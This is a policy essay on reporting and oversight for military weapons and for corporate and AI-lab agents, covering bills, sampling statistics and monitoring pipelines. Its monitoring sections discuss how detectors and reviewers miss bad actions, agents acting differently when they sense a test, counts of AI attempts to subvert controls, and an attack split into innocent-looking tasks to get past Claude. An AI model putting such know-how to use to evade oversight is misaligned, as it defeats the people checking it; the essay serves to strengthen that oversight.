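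DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial of AI in the Pentagon's classification process, which a department memo blames for "dysfunction". The AI might help release old records sooner, but it might also mark a report secret for reasons that nobody can explain. The trial should therefore log each marking and let a person overrule it.

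### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them.

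These checks come before a weapon is used. The directive also calls for technology that the department's staff can audit, but it sets no deadline for telling Congress that a weapon has chosen the wrong target. Congress has separately required an annual report until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the reviews happen. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report that found no weapon known to have gone through the senior review the directive had required since 2012. In January 2023, campaigners asked whether any weapon had gone through it since the 2019 report. An official replied that he could not comment on individual systems, which left the question open.

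NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. People initiate actions now, but the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. That period ended in September, so a newer directive may have replaced the 2023 one.

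The Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo about a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October.

### Forty-eight hours after a cyber operation

The directive doesn't cover agents that break into computers. The 2023 version excludes autonomous systems for cyberspace operations, as did an older version quoted by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. Section 395 of title 10 of the US Code applies to them instead. It requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation.

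An operation is sensitive if it meets three conditions:

- The US armed forces carry it out, or a foreign partner does so in coordination with them.
- They intend it to have a cyber effect on a terrorist organisation, or on a country with which the United States isn't openly fighting.
- It carries a substantial risk, such as damage to bystanders' systems, political retaliation or unwanted detection, or the secretary decides that it is appropriate to report.

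Covert action is exempt, because it has its own rules on notice, and so are training exercises to which every affected country has agreed.

The law works reasonably well when a commander approves a single planned operation and a team carries it out. It's much less clear how it applies when the commander approves a goal, such as disabling a criminal group's servers, and hundreds of agents pursue it for six weeks. If the whole campaign is one operation, the 48-hour notice period might start only when the campaign ends. If every action is an operation, the committees could receive more notices than they can read. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took 17,613 actions by Dubach's count. At two minutes per notice, a committee's staff would need about 587 hours to read that many.

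The conditions also depend on what people intended and estimated. Officials assess the risk of retaliation when they plan an operation, but an agent may find a route nobody assessed, through a telephone company in a third country. If it crashes the company's network, lawyers could argue that the damage needs no separate notice because nobody intended an effect there. Another part of the definition covers operations that turn out to cause significant side effects, but somebody has to detect those effects first.

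Congress could keep the existing rule and add triggers that software can check. The first notice would be due 48 hours after the agents first affected a foreign system. Another would follow whenever they entered a new country or a type of system the approval didn't cover, such as a hospital's. At the end of the campaign, the committees would receive the total number of systems entered. A six-week campaign might produce five notices, which a small staff could read properly.

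### Three bills in the Senate

Senators introduced three bills in 2026 that would put rules on military AI into law. Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), and Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*.

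| | Kelly | Schiff (HALO Act) | Coons and Reed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of engagements | Target selection data, decision logic and operator actions, as far as practicable | The same, plus the accountable commander | No specific duty |
| Accountable officer for each engagement | Not required | Required, for each engagement or "class of engagements" | Not required |
| Incident collection | Central repository that includes near misses | Central repository run by the department's head of weapons testing | None |
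| Reports to Congress | Compliance reports and classified briefings, twice a year | After-action reports on significant uses of AI, twice a year | Annual report on how the department administers the law |
| Hacking agents | Incidents probably covered, engagement records doubtful | No engagement records, but significant uses go in the after-action reports | Exempt from review if reasonably judged non-lethal |

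Suppose a commander authorises a group of drones to destroy artillery inside a ten-kilometre square for six hours, and one of them hits a farm truck. The target selection data would include the images the drone used. The record of its decision logic might show that the software rated the truck 83% likely to be artillery, above the 80% threshold for firing. The record of the operator's actions might show only that the operator did not respond to an alert that appeared 20 seconds before the strike. An investigator could then ask who set the threshold at 80% and why the operator was given only 20 seconds to respond.

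"Decision logic" may be less informative than it sounds, because nobody can write down exactly why a large neural network produced 83%. The department would have to keep enough information for investigators to repeat the calculation.

Kelly's bill has the best trigger for learning about errors. It would require a report when a system selects a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fires. An operator who stops a drone before it hits such a target would have to report a near miss. The bill would require the Defense Department to model its reporting on aviation, where NASA collects pilots' reports because the FAA can punish pilots. But the department would run the repository itself, with no separate body to hold the reports or remove operators' names. Operators could still raise concerns about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal.

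Only the HALO Act requires a named officer to answer for each use, whatever the AI contributed. It defines the "designated commander" as the highest-ranking officer with operational or administrative command over the weapon, who could be a general thousands of miles away who has never heard of the ten-kilometre square. The definition avoids blaming a junior operator, but naming an officer does little if that officer didn't know about the mission. The phrase "class of engagements" adds to the problem, since one general could be named for every drone strike in a year. It would be better to name the officer who set the area, the targets and the time limit.

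Coons and Reed's bill concentrates on review before use. It allows a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and notifies the defense committees, and no committee objects within 30 days. But the bill creates no record that would help legislators find out later whether the secretary was right.

The bills also differ in what they cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, warns that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Kelly, Coons and Reed define them as weapons that can select *and* engage targets without further human intervention. Schiff's definition is "identify, select, *or* engage", and his bill also covers semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person chooses the targets. Most of his bill's rules don't apply to systems that only identify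 potential targets. If software picks a target and a soldier fires, the HALO Act clearly requires a record. Whether Kelly's bill requires one depends on a separate phrase, "artificial intelligence capability", which the bill doesn't define.

All three have their weakest rules for agents that hack, although AI developers' own incidents in 2026 mostly involved agents entering computers. Military hackers may need more secrecy than drone crews, but they should still keep a log and restrict who can read it.

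None of the three bills has become law. Schiff introduced the HALO Act on 8 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee, according to its official text. All three bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) expects Reed to chair that committee. Reed may therefore be the most influential of the sponsors, and his bill has the fewest duties to report after the fact.

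### The Defense Department's incident programme

In May 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a reporting programme for all of the Defense Department's AI, from weapons to payroll. The law firm Wiley describes the draft in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). An incident would include any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or declines materially in performance. The programme would also cover exploitable weaknesses. Soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could make protected disclosures.

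The protection is limited. According to Wiley, a person who reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Suppose a contractor reports that its targeting software confuses ambulances with trucks. The department couldn't cancel the contract because of the report, but it could presumably cancel it because of the fault. That's hard to avoid, since no army should have to keep buying dangerous software. But the contractor's lawyers will see the risk and may advise it to repair the fault without reporting it.

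The HALO Act provides confidentiality to people who raise concerns about AI, except where there is "significant misconduct". The text doesn't make clear whose misconduct counts, so a soldier who reported a possible war crime might lose the protection.

MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* reports that the committee approved the annual defence bill, including the programme, on 4 June. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists the programme among the provisions that the House narrowly passed on 22 July. The Senate's version stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46. Greenberg Traurig reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise, which faces the same January deadline. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026),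 reports that lawmakers were still trying to add language on chip exports at the beginning of December. As of early December, the programme is still a proposal.

Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill from October that would have the secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urges Congress to write safeguards into the defence bill.

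### When the report comes after a death

Reporting cannot help a person whom a weapon has already killed, whereas a company can recover a stolen payment. Critics of autonomous weapons also worry that promising a review afterwards makes weak control beforehand easier to accept. For example, a programme manager could defend a drone that nobody can call back by citing the quality of its log.

The text of Kelly's bill gives this worry some support. It requires a way for operators to intervene or stop the use of force, but only "when appropriate given system design". That exception is reasonable for a missile that reaches its target in four seconds, but designers could also leave out the means of stopping a weapon and then argue that its design made stopping inappropriate. The stricter wording of the HALO Act also leaves some uncertainty. It would require the department to stop using any weapon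 that fails its rules, but the same paragraph calls for a justification, "if any", for continuing to use it.

Still, getting rid of the records would not prevent deaths. In 2026, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. Investigators of such a strike need to know how the building got onto the target list, how old the information was and who checked it, whether or not software helped choose the target. Without those records, they can't tell a crime from a mistake, and outdated information could put another school on the list.

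The objection is right about what records can't do, but they are still worth keeping. A weapon should be approved only if its use would be acceptable without later review, and its use should then be reviewed anyway. The HALO Act comes closest to this approach because it combines records with limits on time, area and targets, and with a ban on choosing new targets after communications fail.

A military could also restrict how a weapon is used next if its records are incomplete. If a unit's drones came back with incomplete logs, its commander might have to approve each strike individually until somebody fixed the fault. Commanders would reasonably object that an attack drone usually destroys its log when it explodes, and that enemy jamming can stop it from sending a copy first. The rule would be hardest on units in the heaviest fighting, but that's also where autonomous weapons will make many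 of their decisions and where an investigator is least likely to find a witness.

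## How reporting can keep up as more tasks are automated

An army can probably investigate every drone strike that goes badly wrong, because there are few of them, but a company can't review routine work as closely. A company with a hundred invoice agents would need about 250 people to read a report on every payment, at two minutes each.

### More agents with more power to act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, counted 177,436 tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. It sorts them into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over that period.

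Download counts are only a rough guide to what agents do, because a developer who tries a payment tool once counts the same as one whose agent uses it all night. About 90% of the downloads were of tools for software work, so the figures mostly cover programmers. Stein also cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed them no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Many companies can therefore still follow what their agents do.

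AI developers are much further along in automating tasks. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Reading those decisions at two minutes each would take about 18,500 people a full year. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code is already the constraint there.

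### What a random sample can find

The cheapest way to reduce the reading is to take a random sample. If a share p of all actions is bad, each action has a chance of 1 − p of being fine. The chance that n randomly chosen actions are all fine is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that the sample contains at least one bad action is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of actions that are bad | Sample needed for a 95% chance of containing one | Reading time at two minutes each |
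|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours |

When the number of actions is large, the sample size needed depends on how rare the bad ones are and barely on the total. If bad actions were equally rare in both cases, Anthropic would need to read about as many of its billion decisions as a company would need to read of its million payments.

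As with METR's transcripts, a random sample can show whether a problem is common but will miss most individual cases. If a million payments include 100 bad ones, a sample of 30,000 will contain three of them on average, leaving the other 97 suppliers still unpaid. A reviewer who recognises only 80% of the bad payments she reads needs to read about 37,400 payments for a 95% chance of spotting at least one.

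The company should draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that neither the agent nor its operator knows which actions someone will read. The company can also sample a larger share of the riskier actions, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall rate.

### Ten thousand flags

A company can instead have software read everything and pass suspicious actions to a person. Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags only 1% of good ones. That sounds accurate, but a million actions with 100 bad ones among them would produce these results:

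| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 95 | 5 |
| Good actions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, because good actions are so much more common than bad ones that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber the bad actions the detector catches. The detector still saves a great deal of work. A reviewer could read the 10,094 flags in about 336 hours, while reading all million actions would take more than 33,000. But the reviewer would still have to read about 106 flags, which would take three and a half hours, for each bad action found.

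Reducing false flags helps her more than catching the last few bad actions. If the detector wrongly flagged one good action in 10,000, she would have only about 195 flags to read, or six and a half hours of work. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would find four more bad actions and leave her workload almost unchanged. The easiest way to reduce false flags is to make the detector less sensitive, but it then usually misses more bad actions.

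Anthropic monitors agents in several stages. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, about one in 47,000. An offline monitor examines what agents have already done. Mint reports that this monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives its flag rate as one or two in every 1,000. If both figures count transcripts, the monitor checks 50 to 100 million a week, and people read one in every one to two million.

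That can work if the software ranks cases well. In the example, 50 flags chosen at random from the 10,094 would contain half a bad action on average, while the top 50 from a perfect ranking would all be bad. The number of cases people read therefore doesn't show how many bad actions they miss.

Sampling can't easily find the five bad actions the detector missed. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of them, someone would have to read about 45% of the unflagged actions. Developers therefore test their monitors with invented examples of bad behaviour. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish enough for outsiders to judge how well their after-the-fact monitoring works overall.

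Software can check other software, but people may struggle to understand and verify an oversight system that itself consists of AI, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn in a statement of research priorities from an international meeting in Singapore.

Letting people appeal to a human reviewer can correct some of these errors. The unpaid supplier could ask the reviewer to reopen a case that the software dismissed, and an employee could complain that the monitor had blocked a harmless action. Employees' complaints would also help the company estimate how often its monitor is wrong. The reviewer should have access to the log and should not be the person who set up the filter.

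An appeals process doesn't help people who don't know that an agent harmed them. Like any open channel, it may also fill up with complaints written by agents.

### How well people review the records

There is little direct evidence of how well people review agents' records. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, say it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. They suggest that companies look back at past work to find out, but rank this among the hardest of their proposed measurements to carry out.

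Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues from 2021, cited by Shi and DiFranzo, suggest that people may accept an AI system's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. Interrupting them helps only if it makes them think rather than click again. Psychologists have also found that people who search images for a target miss it more often when targets are rare. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false flags may likewise be more likely to miss a real one, though reading a log is a different task from searching an image.

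A company can measure how many bad records its reviewers catch by adding known bad ones to their queue. Airports do something similar when they add images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff examine. Suppose the company plants 50 false invoices in a month and the finance manager catches 30, or 60%. If she also found six real cases of fraud, there were probably about ten. That estimate will be too low if the planted invoices are easier to spot than real fraud. Someone also has to make sure that nobody pays the planted invoices.

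### Sorting actions by stakes

Reviewers should first examine actions that could do serious harm or that nobody can undo. To gauge potential harm, Stein uses a US government survey in which workers report how their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. The answers give each occupation a score from 0 to 100, and Stein matches each tool to the occupation whose work it supports. Scores below 50 are low stakes, 50 to 75 medium and above 75 high. Most action tools are medium stakes, while tools for financial trades are high.

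The scale would help a regulator start sorting thousands of tools quickly, but it is too crude to be a company's only measure. It rates a tool for grading students in bulk as low-stakes, even though a student could lose a university place because of a wrong grade. It also does not account for whether an action can be undone, so it rates editing a file as medium-stakes whether or not the company has a backup.

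The invoice company could combine stakes with reversibility:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Rename a saved invoice: count it in the monthly summary | Email a supplier a receipt: read a random sample |
| **High stakes** | Change the list of approved suppliers: report it at once | Pay a new account: a person approves it first, and every payment appears in the next morning's report |

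Actions can often be undone only for a limited time. The manager can restore the old supplier list in seconds, but that won't reverse a payment the agent has already made using the new one. If the agent changes the list at 11 p.m. and starts paying at midnight, a report at nine the next morning comes too late. The company could make the agent wait a day before using the new list, which would give the manager time to read the report.

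General-purpose tools also make the tiers hard to apply. A tool that lets an agent click a mouse can close an advertisement or approve a loan, so the tool's name doesn't indicate the stakes. Tools that work in open environments such as the web made up 14% of those in Stein's study but 45% of downloads. The harness has to sort these tools' actions by their effect, for example by treating any click that submits a form as high-stakes unless the website is on an approved list.

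Whoever sets the tiers may also want to keep the workload down. If a department moves supplier changes to the lowest tier because the reports are a nuisance, it should have to record who decided this and why.

### Summaries, registers and slower agents

For low-stakes actions, a summary at the end of the month may be the only report anyone reads. But a good total can hide a serious problem for one person or firm. If 99.9% of the month's 12,000 payments went through without a complaint, the other 12 might be spread across 12 suppliers, or all owed to one small firm that can no longer pay its staff. The summary should list the suppliers with the most complaints as well as the total. It should also give the number of flags nobody has read and the number of actions that didn't fit any category, since a new kind of mistake will often appear there first.

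A register lists each agent, what it may do and who is responsible for it. If a bank asks about a strange payment, the company can look up the agent's identifier and find someone to question. Bengio and colleagues include traceable identity among their ten principles for managing agents. Chan and colleagues say that lists of what AI systems have permission to do are among the easier things for a company to start tracking.

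Registers go out of date quickly. Agents can start other agents that exist for only a few minutes, and developers increasingly use AI to build the tools agents use. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new tool packages in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. An annual survey of staff would miss most of these changes. It's better to have the harness register each agent at startup, and to refuse passwords to any agent that lacks an entry or an owner.

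Even an accurate register can assign responsibility to someone who has no real control. If a company has 30,000 agents and 1,000 engineers, each engineer owns 30 agents on average. An engineer can't follow 30 agents at once, so the register would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures she had little control over. The company could limit how many agents one person may own and set a lower limit for agents that can move money or delete data.

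The company could also slow the agents down. Suppose the manager can review 30 records in the hour she has each day. If the flagged payments waiting would take her more than two days to review, the harness could stop making payments of that type until she catches up. Suppliers would complain about the delay, and the company would then have to choose openly whether to add reviewers, improve the detector or accept more risk. Without such a rule, the company takes on more risk even though nobody has decided to.

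### What a clean record proves

Companies want to stop checking agents that have done well. Under Cheng and colleagues' framework, described at the beginning, an agent gets more autonomy once it has proved reliable. The sampling formula gives the amount of evidence needed to establish that reliability.

If an agent has completed n tasks without a failure, a company can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of no failures in n tasks would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n.

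| Clean record | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 400 payments (one night) | 1 in 133 |
| 12,000 payments (30 nights) | 1 in 4,000 |
| 30,000 payments (75 nights) | 1 in 10,000 |

A month without a bad payment can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 4,000, at which the agent would make three bad payments in an average month. A record with one failure is still useful, but the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of payments.

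The calculation counts only failures that somebody would have detected. If the company checked 600 of the month's 12,000 payments, n is 600, and the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 200. If its checks catch only half of all failures, that limit doubles. A department that wants more autonomy for its agent has a reason to check less thoroughly, so someone outside the department should count the failures.

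The tasks in the record also have to be similar to one another. In the earlier example, three of each night's 400 invoices ask for payment to a new account. After a month the agent has handled only 90 of these, so a clean record shows only that its failure rate on them is probably below 1 in 30. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 10,000 nights, or about 27 years. Most of the record would come from routine payments to familiar suppliers, and very little from payments to new accounts, which are the most likely to go to a fraudster. The company could reasonably stop requiring approval for routine payments after a few months, but it should keep requiring it for payments to new accounts.

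The count should start again for any new kind of task, such as paying suppliers abroad. It should also restart when the vendor replaces the model, because the old record belongs to a different system. Vendors update their models so often that a company might never collect 30,000 payments on one version. The company could test each new version on old invoices first, although an agent may behave differently if it can tell it's being tested.

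Fraud is harder to allow for, because fraudsters can learn which payments a company has stopped checking. An agent that has never paid a false invoice may also not have received a convincing one.

The rule also leaves out the cost of a failure. A failure rate of 1 in 4,000 costs an average of 2p per payment if each failure loses £80, and £12 if each loses £48,000. The company should therefore set the required record for each type of task according to what a failure would cost, and withdraw autonomy when the record gets worse.

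### When several agents cause the harm together

A company's purchasing agent creates orders, and its invoice agent pays any invoice that matches one. A fraudster persuades the purchasing agent to order £20,000 of printer parts from a firm that doesn't exist, then sends an invoice. The invoice agent finds the matching order and pays. The invoice agent's report is accurate and shows no departure from its instructions, and the purchasing agent's report shows an ordinary order. To detect the fraud, someone has to read both reports and check whether the parts arrived.

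*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the European Commission's draft guidelines for Article 73 of the AI Act would miss cases like this because they assume that a single system causes each incident in a single event.

Pricing software in Germany's fuel market is one of their counterexamples. The programs reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between the companies. Suppose two petrol stations each use software that sets the price a penny above the other's last price. Starting from £1.40 a litre, twenty changes bring the price to £1.60, though neither station raises its own price by more than 2p at a time. Each station's log would show a program following a simple rule. A trigger based on one agent's behaviour would never produce a report, but one based on the market could, for instance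 when the average local price rises by 10% in a week while the price of crude oil doesn't.

They also point to a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A state-linked group divided the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent to Claude. No single task was clearly an incident, so the draft might not have required a report, even though the attack as a whole was serious.

The criticism is good, though the Act itself is somewhat broader than the draft guidelines they describe. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system leads to harm "directly or indirectly", which could cover a system that only contributed to the harm. The harder, practical problem is that a provider can't report its part in a joint failure it can't see. Fernández Ashman and colleagues therefore want users, researchers and whistleblowers to have a way to report, and they found no structured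 route in the draft.

A form could let a company report its agent's part in an incident without accepting that the agent caused it. The company would list the other systems it knows were involved, and all the reports would share one incident number so that the regulator could put them together. Companies will be tempted to describe every failure as a joint one, so whoever connected the agents should have to answer for the result. In the printer case, that is the manager who allowed one agent's order to authorise another agent's payment.

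Copies of an agent can also fail together because, as Stein warns, a fault in a widely used model spreads to every agent built on it. A clean record is then less reassuring, because the rule of three assumes that failures are independent. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that the invoice agent makes one bad payment every 25 nights, or that it gets all 400 payments wrong on one night in 10,000, perhaps after a faulty update. A clean run of 75 nights makes the first unlikely but is very weak evidence against the second, because for failures that affect a whole night the company has 75 observations instead of 30,000.

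Monitoring therefore has to cover behaviour across agents as well as each agent individually. Anthropic says its offline system should catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents were using one message board, so a reviewer with a single transcript would have seen very little of the attack. Bengio and colleagues note that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than those for single agents and are still being researched.

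### When AI does the research on AI

Agents at AI companies now help build the next generation of models, including models that may monitor other agents. An error in this work can last longer than an error in a payment. Suppose an agent cleans a set of training examples and accidentally removes most of the ones where a model admits a mistake. The next model may then overstate its work more often. If the company uses that model to review agents' reports, the reviewer will have the fault it's meant to detect.

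Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its AI research and development its models do. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL4, a model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of this work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the measured work was at AL5.

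The 26% figure measures automation and doesn't show how well people supervise it. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap because agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, and because researchers who no longer do the work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave far more detailed records than human researchers do and a company can monitor them continuously, which few people would accept.

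Chan and colleagues propose 14 measurements and recommend reading them together. For example, a rise in high-stakes decisions made by AI is more worrying if people are also finding more defects in its work. AI's part in high-stakes decisions and how researchers spend their time are among the easiest measurements to start with. Counting attempts by AI systems to subvert the company's controls takes more effort. The paper suggests confidential reports for governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals.

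Totals across companies would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one careless company among several careful ones. A regulator should therefore see each company's figures, even if it publishes only the total.

Figures from inside a company also need checking. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, that would change the result by five percentage points. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. It also criticised the report's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A report that states only whether research is fully automated would miss that speed-up.

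METR published a more extensive investigation on 5 November 2026. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, and thezvi's commentary on the investigation, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

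Anthropic removed much from the published version, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to speed up too. The second reason is stronger, since a report meant to reduce a risk shouldn't increase it. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

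US law may eventually require some of this information. California already receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two federal bills that would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to submit regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. They would also have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report on an internal model that has shown, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

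The second trigger is useful because it applies even if nothing has gone wrong. But "materially" leaves a lot to the developer's judgment, and the developer could argue for months about whether a 20% speed-up qualifies. A quarterly report with the same few measurements each time would avoid that argument and let officials see the trend. Fist and colleagues would have Congress require companies to disclose publicly how they manage the risks and what incidents occur, but leave publication of the science of AI progress voluntary.

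Anthropic has also promised to admit evaluators from several outside organisations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the evaluators will have access to systems and data comparable to what Anthropic's own employees have. Raj adds that they are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the main measurements. They could check whether the 50 cases that reach people each week are the right ones by planting known cases at the start of the process and counting how many arrive. They will be as short of time as everyone else, so Anthropic should let them choose what to read.
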